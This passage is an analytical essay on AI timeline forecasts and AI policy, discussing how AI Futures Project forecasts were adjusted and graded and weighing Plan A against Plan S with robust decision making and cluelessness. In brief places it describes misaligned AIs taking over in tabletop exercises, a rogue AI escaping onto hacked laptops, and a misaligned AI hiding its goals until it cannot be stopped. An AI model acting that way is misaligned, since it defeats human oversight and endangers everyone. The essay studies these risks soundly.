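Lifland pushed back his median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet and possible shortages of training data. He had also allowed for undiscovered mistakes when *AI 2027* came out. Its model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he distrusted the model, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. In December 2025 he made a smaller correction for such mistakes because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

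Lifland expected unknown mistakes to make takeoff slower too, but he thought that the automation of chip production and the wider economy, which the model omits, would outweigh this. The adequacy formula shows how strong this claim is. If there is a 60% chance that the model is adequate for this question, he would need an outside estimate of about 86% to raise the probability of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%. That is high, but Brendan Halstead, who builds the model with him, holds a similar view. Halstead wrote in the August 2026 update that accounting for automated chip research and production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

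Kokotajlo kept the model's median but moved probability into both tails, with a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He widened the forecast because he had reasons to adjust it in both directions. He had an intuition that automated coding was less than five years away and private information that favoured earlier dates, but a general wish to be cautious favoured later ones. Readers can evaluate the intuition against his record, but they can't evaluate the private information.

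Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians more than a year earlier. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. (In December, Lifland had given mid-2032.) METR had published a new version of its time-horizon tests, and new AI models had kept up with the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

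As with Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, these changes were new values for quantities already in the model, and none concerned an omitted effect. They cancelled out all of Lifland's correction, leaving his median slightly earlier than the uncorrected output from December. His correction may still have been right given what he knew at the time.

#### Three methods that agree

The August 2026 update from AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive, in addition to time horizons. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19:

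log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date around May 2028, but the present uplift is very uncertain. The wait is about 13 months with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, and about 44 months with a 1.04-fold speed-up, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Such agreement can be valuable. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for using separate arguments about black holes. The study argued that any black holes the collider produced would decay, that even if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, the long lives of certain stars would still show that black holes grow too slowly to be dangerous.

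The three AI methods are less independent than that. They set the capability needed for an Automated Coder in different ways, but the same model then projects when AI will reach that level. If the model omits something that slows the growth of capability, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the parameters. Kokotajlo says he didn't work out the results in his head before guessing, but the team admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement between the methods therefore deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate teams with separate models would.

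#### Turning omissions into random draws

Halstead made the most explicit corrections of the three. He added the effects omitted from his takeoff simulations as random limits on takeoff length. To allow for faster chip production, each run drew a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. To allow for unknown sequential steps, each run had a 25% chance of a minimum of six months. Readers can disagree with a specific number, for example by removing the two-year limit. The limits could shorten very long takeoffs and lengthen very short ones without shifting all those in between.

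Corrections to separate milestones can also be inconsistent with each other. A reader of the August update, quoting figures from AI Futures Project, noticed that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was November 2028, one month earlier than his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Top experts' work includes AI research, so one would expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to come first.

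A reader can account for the deliberate slowdown that these forecasts now leave out by reusing the adequacy formula with "no slowdown" in place of "model adequate". Suppose the reader accepts Halstead's 60% as the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 without a serious slowdown, and assumes a 30% chance of such a slowdown and a 20% chance that the coder arrives by that date despite one. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%.

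### How AI 2027's early predictions turned out

Judgement can be wrong, so it helps to know how earlier forecasts turned out. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the predicted pace for each of 15 quantitative predictions, and concluded that progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

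Results varied a great deal between measures:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the numbers. They averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of ability. That is a sensible reason, but another team could have reported 84% from the same data.

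The forecast in *AI 2027* of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly partly because its starting point was wrong. AI Futures Project explains that *AI 2027* came out before METR's randomised trial, in which developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The graders then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the story, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start. In a comment on Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders adds that the low score reflects a change in their view of the size of the speed-up more than of how fast it was growing.

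By August 2026, the team had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in what it counted. It removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, dropped one about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and graded public and internal AI systems separately.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use these grades to forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected chips and staff to grow more slowly in future, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, the August update puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast a month earlier to account for this. The method assumes that the ratio will hold when the scenario stops following existing trends and AI begins to accelerate its own development,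 an assumption that observations from 2025 cannot test.

The individual errors are more informative than the average. The team says its largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, though it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. In the story, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The team also overestimated how well AI companies would protect themselves against intruders and how far ahead the leader would be. By contrast, it judged that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the story. These are too few cases to generalise from safely, but several of the largest errors concern governments, the public and competition, where critics had found most of the omissions.

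The people who made the predictions also graded them, and some predictions are too vague to grade strictly. One reader pointed out that the scenario describes models as updated "frequently" without specifying how often. An outside grader might have marked more of the story as wrong or untestable.

### Forecasts over longer distances

*AI 2027* was less than a year old when its authors first graded it. Forecasts that people can check after decades are rare. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, a 2023 paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues, studies some. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and various borders to change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

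Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy on borders also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. These results are more encouraging than the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects in which change is rare, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a world with superintelligence would be nearly the opposite.

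Rare events also make such forecasts hard to score. The study recalculated its results for alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasts of AI takeover are especially hard to score, because the event can happen at most once and there may be nobody left to check them.

Accuracy seems to fade sooner on faster-moving questions. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of political experts' predictions in an earlier study declined towards chance about five years ahead. AI Futures Project accepts that forecasts become less reliable further ahead, and a footnote to its December 2025 forecasts gives the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. Its simulations still run into the 2050s and beyond,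 though the team thinks reality is more likely to have diverged from the model by then.

The adequacy formula can include this decline. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of remaining adequate each year, that it gives a 40% chance of catastrophe at every distance, and that the outside estimate stays at 15%:

| Years ahead | Chance that the model is still adequate | Resulting probability |
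|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 38% |
| 5 | 59% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 24% |
| 25 | 7% | 17% |

After 25 years, the model contributes almost nothing to the forecast, which is close to the outside estimate. Refining the model to improve forecasts that far ahead would be a waste of effort, because nearly all the uncertainty is about what happens if the model is wrong.

#### Forecasters who expected too little

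Low trust in a model doesn't always mean that its dates are too early. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), FRI compared their shorter-term predictions with events. These are the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved by mid-2025:

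| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best general forecasting records underestimated it more. Their caution about dramatic change serves them well on most political questions but may have hurt them here. However, the four tests are related, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain all four results.

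*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took forecasters' predictions from the same tournament for quantities such as spending on AI and entered them into an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. In a separate survey, the forecasters' overall judgement was that it would arrive later than the model estimated. They may have been correcting for something the model omits, or they may have found its answer too strange. Lifland's distrust of a model in 2025 seems to have improved his forecast, but the tournament's record on AI tests is a reason to suspect that such caution can also go too far.

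Adding a fixed correction for underestimating AI would be a mistake, because the direction of forecasting errors has depended on the measure and the year. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo cite in their grading, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. One participant writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own answers were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic about revenue.

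### From early success to later claims

Even if a scenario matched events perfectly up to 2026, this would support its later parts only to the extent that those events were less likely under rival views. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to the view that AI research will soon run away from human control, and 60% to the view that progress will level off first. If the events of 2025 had a probability of 60% under the first view and 50% under the second, their occurrence raises the probability of the first view from 40% to only 44%, because they were almost as likely under the second.

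Test scores have another weakness as evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. But it also notes that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think the tests measure the wrong things. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. High scores in 2026 would not settle their disagreement.

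Defenders of scenario forecasting can reasonably reply that many rivals did in fact predict something else. When Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, plenty of people expected language models to run into a limit well before they could reason or act as agents. He has since complained that sceptics kept announcing limitations that developers then overcame. If the rival view had given what happened a probability of 15% and his had given it 60%, the same calculation would raise the probability of his view from 40% to 73%. His success also counts in favour of his judgement more generally, and he relied mostly on intuition in 2021, as he does for much of what the models leave out.

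This reply is strongest for the claims closest to the evidence. The sceptics who lost in 2021 doubted that AI could do certain kinds of work. Their loss makes the next steps in *AI 2027* more credible, because those steps involve AI doing more of that work. Part of the acceleration should also be visible before it is complete. If coding uplift keeps doubling every few months, the case for rapid automation of AI research will get stronger well before superintelligence exists.

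The success of *What 2026 looks like* has much less bearing on what an AI would want, whether it could hide this for years, or how governments would share power afterwards. Someone could have agreed with every line of the post and still disagreed with Kokotajlo about all three. Many people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and his post became famous after it proved accurate, so part of its success may be the luck expected in the best of many attempts. *AI 2027* is a fairer test, because it became famous before anyone could check it.

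## How omitted effects should change a scenario's recommendations

A forecast that stops at superintelligence can lead to the wrong recommendation even if it is right about everything up to that point. Suppose a government has to choose between two plans for AI, with these invented risks of catastrophe:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the horizon | 10% | 3% |
| Risk after the horizon, if the world gets that far | 10% | 20% |
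| Overall chance of survival | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.97 × 0.80 = 77.6% |

An adviser who looks only at the first row will recommend Plan 2, although the world is more likely to survive under Plan 1. The two plans would be equally safe if Plan 2's later risk, r, satisfied

0.97 × (1 − r) = 0.81

r ≈ 16.5%

So if the adviser trusts the other figures, it is enough to know whether Plan 2's later risk is above or below 16.5%.

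Many omitted effects don't change the advice. Suppose the adviser overlooked a danger that would destroy 30% of the worlds that would otherwise survive under each plan. The chance of survival would fall to about 57% under Plan 1 and 54% under Plan 2. That is a large change to the forecast, but the government should still choose Plan 1. An omission changes a recommendation only if it affects one plan more than another. A forecaster who uses the adequacy formula to compare plans therefore needs a separate outside estimate for each plan.

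### A slowdown or a shutdown

*AI 2040* presents a choice between Plan A, which slows AI down by treaty, and Plan S, which freezes its capabilities. Under Plan A, companies keep improving AI under inspection until the mid-2030s, when governments pause at about the level of the best human experts. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the failure he worries about most is regulators approving a dangerous AI because they wrongly think it is safe. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, and says anyone very afraid of it should choose Plan S. A forecast that ended in 2035 might well favour Plan S for that reason.

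Kokotajlo argues for Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown agreement to break down eventually, after which companies would race again at full speed. He thinks they might not know much more about alignment by then, since he doubts that even a decade of research by humans alone would be enough. Plan A is meant to produce vast numbers of expert-level AIs that can do alignment research.

Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as a precedent. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. At 1% a year, the chances are 90% and 61%. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two plans depends on this rate, and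 Kokotajlo says that evidence for stable deals lasting decades would be a strong argument for something like Plan S.

Scott Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long. AI Futures Project estimates that a government that hid 1.5% of the world's AI chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. Training also gets cheaper, so a system that needs a giant data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't find them all. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. Alexander thinks this last reason would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

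Kokotajlo says a secret project is a greater threat under Plan S because the public projects would not be advancing. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of the public projects to stay ahead of the secret one. The public projects shouldn't go too fast, though, since the secret project would probably be stealing much of their progress.

The *AI 2040* team gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, about the same as in one round of Russian roulette. This sets a standard for Plan S. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown carried a 2% risk while it lasted, and that its collapse would lead to a race with a 50% risk. (Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race under current conditions.) If every other ending were safe, Plan S would match Plan A's 85% chance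 of avoiding catastrophe only if its chance of collapsing into a race were no more than about 27%:

0.98 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.85

A recommendation does good by making a plan more likely, so its value depends on how much it raises the chance of adoption and how much safer the plan is than the alternative. Plan A's low chance of adoption is therefore not in itself a reason to recommend something else. If the alternative carries a 50% risk and Plan A a 15% risk, each percentage point added to Plan A's chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points. The same campaign would do as much good for a weaker plan with a 30% risk if it added 1.75 points to that plan's chance for each point it could have added to Plan A's. These effects are hard to estimate. Kokotajlo doesn't think anybody really knows what will be politically feasible in a few years, including people in Washington, who know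 very well what is feasible now.

### Stored-up computing power

The commenter who objected to letting chip factories grow under Plan S thought research into better chips might matter most. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power doubled every two years during a 20-year freeze, it would grow about 1,000-fold. The explosion that followed would be about 125 times faster, so events that would have taken a year without the freeze would take about three days.

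The commenter's remedy was to cut the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient ones. If the deal then ended, the world would need a long time to rebuild, perhaps long enough to negotiate another deal. The number of hidden chips might also fall as they wore out, their owners sold them or somebody informed the inspectors.

A member of the *AI 2040* team said that a similar proposal, to dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced chips, might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage in a world without data centres, whereas it would gain little in a world full of them. The team member imagined negotiations dragging on until 2040 while the secret project made its software ten or a hundred times as efficient. Cutting the supply of chips would therefore make the end of a shutdown safer, but it would also make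 cheating more rewarding.

Plan A has the same problem on a larger scale. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares it to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire. The deal slows software progress from about 2030, but computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By AI Futures Project's own estimate of how computing power affects the speed of an intelligence explosion, the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

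Software would also accumulate under Plan A, because companies publish new algorithms even if the treaty members consider them too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could then use all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected another was preparing to start one.

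The 600-fold figure is probably too high. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a company has. For example, more chips can't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Ord similarly argues that rounds of improvement have a minimum length. But even if fixed delays stretched an explosion to six weeks, governments would still have far less time to respond than if it took a year.

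How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson points out that if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't do much more harm. But if the risk of extinction is only 10%, and shortages of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion, the stored chips could make things much worse. People who agree about what the chips would do could therefore still disagree about Plan A.

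#### The promise to destroy the chips

Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival government to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres without invading it, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

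Davidson doubts that a government could detect a rival's violation and destroy the rival's data centres within days, which might be all the time it had. He worries even more that it would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks first. The same fear would discourage a government from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

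China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. But the threat doesn't apply to the pre-deal chips each country keeps in storage, and China has only 8% of those, compared with 80% for the United States. After mutual destruction, China would have a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half.

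Kokotajlo accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to destroy the data centres. He imagines that the deal has held for several years, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and a new American president strongly favours AI. Some American companies then say they see a safe path to superintelligence and start to pursue it. Foreign governments would destroy the chips if they were frightened enough, and would let the companies go ahead only if they thought things would probably turn out fine. They could be wrong, but he considers this much better than a race today, because scientists and regulators would have had years to study the problem.

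This answer assumes that governments would act whenever the danger was great enough. Davidson objects that acting would be so damaging that they might accept a very large danger instead. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AIs control of weapons before the handoff, which Plan A postpones until people are sure they can trust the AIs.

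#### Evidence from war games

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and about ten began with the United States and China wanting a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo reports that these went much better on average than the others. In one that went badly, governments limited computing power but couldn't see what companies were doing with it. Alignment research made little progress in several years, partly because few people could work with the AIs, and then a new administration removed the limits. A rapid race to superintelligence followed, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

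These games are weak evidence because the players knew which danger the organisers were worried about, and ten games can't give a reliable failure rate. Still, they illustrate how a restriction can work for years and then make things worse when it ends. In another Plan A game, researchers aligned the AIs, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

The exercises also have a time limit. Three or four ran out of time with an international agreement in place, a small secret project in America or China, and a rogue AI moving between hacked laptops, so Kokotajlo doesn't know which of the three would have won.

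### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Nobody can give a reliable probability that a president in 2037 would order the destruction of most of the economy. AI Futures Project compares predicting the effects of its policy to predicting how best to fight a third world war, and adds that this case differs even more from past ones. If the probabilities are this uncertain, a government can look for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one.

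Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed this idea into a method called robust decision making, which they described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts and decision-makers first agree on their goals, the available policies, the main uncertainties, and a model that connects them. They then run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and record how each policy performs in each future. Next they look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails. They compare the policies in light of those conditions, redesign the more promising ones, and test them again.

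Lempert and his colleague David Groves used the method to test a Southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when three conditions coincided: the region became drier, climate change reduced the supply of imported water, and less rain than expected seeped into the ground. The agency could start watching for that combination and prepare extra measures without knowing how likely it was.

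One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result that any of the policies would achieve there. The chances of avoiding catastrophe in this table are invented:

| Future | Plan A | Plan S | Plan S with fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty lasts for decades | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| The treaty collapses, and nobody destroys the chips | 60% | 45% | 65% |
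| A government runs a secret project | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| Largest regret | 10 points | 25 points | 30 points |

Plan A is best in only one of the three futures, but it is never far behind the best plan, so it has the smallest maximum regret. If the analysts hadn't thought of secret projects, the table would lack its third row, and the largest regrets would be 10 points for Plan A, 20 for Plan S and only 2 for Plan S with fewer chips. They would then recommend Plan S with fewer chips, the plan that looked worst when secret projects were included. Robust decision making makes a choice depend less on probabilities, but analysts still have to think of the right futures.

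Some measures are easier to defend because they would help under almost any plan. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) includes better ways to verify agreements between governments that distrust each other, and technologies that help society withstand disruption. It also recommends extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. This is harder to call low-regret, because a larger lead might help in a race but could also make a deal harder to reach if China refused any agreement that left it permanently behind, as some critics of Plan A expect.

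Vitalik Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is close or AI will remain a normal technology, so in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz he supports defences that are worth building in both cases, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that they are worth building but doesn't think they would be enough if superintelligence arrived.

Buterin also suggests that both sides of the debate agree in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. People who doubt that AI is dangerous could accept the deal because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines.

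A plan should also be robust to poor execution. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argues that Plan A is reasonably robust because verification and very strong transparency would achieve much of its purpose on their own. The game in which players limited computing power and their plan failed doesn't contradict him, because they left out transparency. But Kokotajlo thinks transparency is probably the part of Plan A that governments are least likely to adopt, so a partial version could easily lack it too, like the plan that failed in the game.

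### Plans that can be undone

A government that can't foresee a policy's effects may prefer one that it can cancel. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of doing ten units of good and a 40% chance of doing ten units of harm, for an expected gain of two units. A reversible version costs one unit more, but the government can avoid all the harm if it notices the problem in time. If p is the chance that it does, the expected gain is

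0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 − 1 = 1 + 4p

The reversible version is better if p is above 25%. Below that, the government would use the way out too rarely to justify its cost. Reversibility has limited value against misaligned AI because, as Kokotajlo warns, a capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until nobody could stop it.

Davidson and Kokotajlo both want to keep their options open, but they disagree about which kind of progress is easier to reverse. Forethought recommends starting with a ban on new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly, which is the opposite of Plan A. If this went badly, governments could still switch to building more data centres. Switching the other way would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories, which their owners would fight. NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against American limits on its exports.

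Kokotajlo replies that governments can destroy chips but "can't really uninvent algorithms", so a more capable kind of AI will remain available once a company has invented it. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful chips would let developers use a safer method, such as having AIs reason in readable text, even if it needed ten times as much computing power. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, but says that researchers will eventually have to learn to align the less readable systems.

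The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reversible". A data centre is physically easy to destroy, but doing so is politically difficult, while a published algorithm is hard to suppress by any means. Whether to grow chips or software first depends on whether the political obstacle to destroying data centres is greater than the difficulty of suppressing algorithms, and neither man claims to be certain. Davidson only leans towards his own proposal, and Kokotajlo calls it a very reasonable alternative that he would be very happy with.

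#### Publishing all AI research

Plan A requires companies to publish almost everything about how they train their AIs, which it calls total research transparency. A commenter argued that people are too unsure about AI policy to adopt a measure like this, and should favour plans that they can amend later. Companies could stop publishing later, but the methods they had already published would remain known. Another commenter worried that people might use those methods to make existing downloadable models dangerously capable, and inspectors could not recall those models either.

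Kokotajlo answers that China probably gets many American algorithms already because the companies' security is poor, so publication would give away less than it seems. Publication would also let outsiders check whether a company was training its AI to serve the company's own political aims. The plan would also lead to fewer dangerous new methods, because companies would have less reason to search for algorithms they couldn't keep to themselves, and regulators would encourage them to improve AI mainly through larger training runs.

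The first of these arguments depends on security staying poor. If security improved, as Plan A also recommends, publication would give away secrets that companies could otherwise keep. The argument about exposing hidden loyalties is stronger, but exposing them may not require full publication. Kokotajlo describes an alternative in which Chinese AIs inspect an American data centre, report only whether it has broken the rules, and are then deleted. American AIs would do the same in China. Neither side would learn the other's methods, so a government that changed its mind could stop the inspections. The device needed for this doesn't exist yet, and such inspections wouldn't let the public or independent scientists look for mistakes. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be good enough, but he doesn't trust the auditors.

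The handoff to AIs would be harder to reverse than any of these steps. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review of the scenario, observes that the scenario's tone suggests the handoff will go well, though its authors seem careful not to call the decision wise. Someone who values reversibility would want to delay the handoff as long as possible. But a longer delay gives the treaty more time to collapse, which could also cause an irreversible loss.

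### Effects nobody can foresee

Making robust and reversible plans still requires imagining what might go wrong. A deeper problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we may have no idea whether an action's total consequences are good or bad.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, which the bandit couldn't have known. Lenman argues that most of us are in a similar position, because even minor actions can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the effects spread through later generations. We can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences. This is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

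A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman could have led to a tyrant's birth, but so could killing her, and the bandit had no reason to think either choice was more likely to do so. If every unknown harm is matched by an equally likely benefit of the same size, the unknown effects add zero to the expected value, and people can decide based on the effects they foresee. By this reasoning, a government could compare Plans A and S using only the effects that forecasters have identified.

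Lenman rejects assigning equal probabilities to possibilities just because there is no evidence about them. Doing so can give different results depending on how someone lists the possibilities, even when the plans are the same. If the list has two options, that unknown effects favour Plan A or that they don't, the chance that they favour Plan A is one half. If it has three, that they favour Plan A, Plan S or neither, the chance is one third.

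In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends the cancelling reply for what she calls simple cluelessness, in which the possible effects are symmetrical, as they are for the bandit. But she also describes complex cluelessness, in which we have real reasons pointing in different directions and don't know how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that saves children's lives. Saving them affects the size of the population, which could be good or bad in the long run for several reasons that have no obvious tendency to balance.

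The choice between Plans A and S looks like a case of complex cluelessness. A longer shutdown gives people more time to think about what they want from superintelligence, but it also gives a dictator more time to take power and decide for everyone. Lock-in could make both effects last millions of years. They come from different causes and would have different sizes, so a forecaster has no reason to assume they cancel.

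A small improvement to one option helps distinguish a belief that two options are equal from cluelessness about which is better. Someone who judged Plans A and S exactly equal should prefer Plan S once a cure for malaria is added to it. Most people who can't decide between the plans would still be undecided after that, so they don't regard them as equal. At most, they could defend a range for the difference in value between the plans, one that includes both positive and negative values. A small improvement shifts that range slightly but leaves zero inside it.

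Greaves's cases involve effects that we can describe but not weigh. *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025), by Anthony DiGiovanni, extends the problem to effects that we haven't thought of or can describe only vaguely, such as "superintelligence discovers something that changes our ethics". A forecaster can't average over possibilities that she hasn't thought of. DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time, should often suspend judgement about which action is better.

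Unawareness also weakens the reply that omitted effects cancel out. Forecasters notice effects that resemble past events, fit their models or interest their critics, so the effects we have thought of are not a random sample. The unnoticed ones may differ systematically and could favour one plan over the other. We don't know which plan that would be, but this doesn't show that there is no bias.

Governments can avoid part of this problem because they don't have to do the most good for everyone who will ever live. A government that wants its citizens to survive the century can compare treaties without knowing what religions people will follow in a million years. But it shouldn't leave out effects just because they are hard to foresee, as the adviser who recommended Plan 2 did. The collapse of a treaty and the growth of chip supplies are uncertain, but forecasters know in which direction they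 would change the outcome and can say something about how much, so a government should account for them.

Even a rough estimate can settle a choice. In the opening example, if the adviser can say only that Plan 2's later risk is between 5% and 30%, its overall chance of survival is between 68% and 92%. Plan 1's 81% falls inside that range, so the adviser can't rank the two plans. If further work narrowed the later risk to between 18% and 25%, Plan 2's chance of survival would be between 73% and 80%, and Plan 1 would be the better choice throughout that range. An effect that nobody had thought of could still change that answer.
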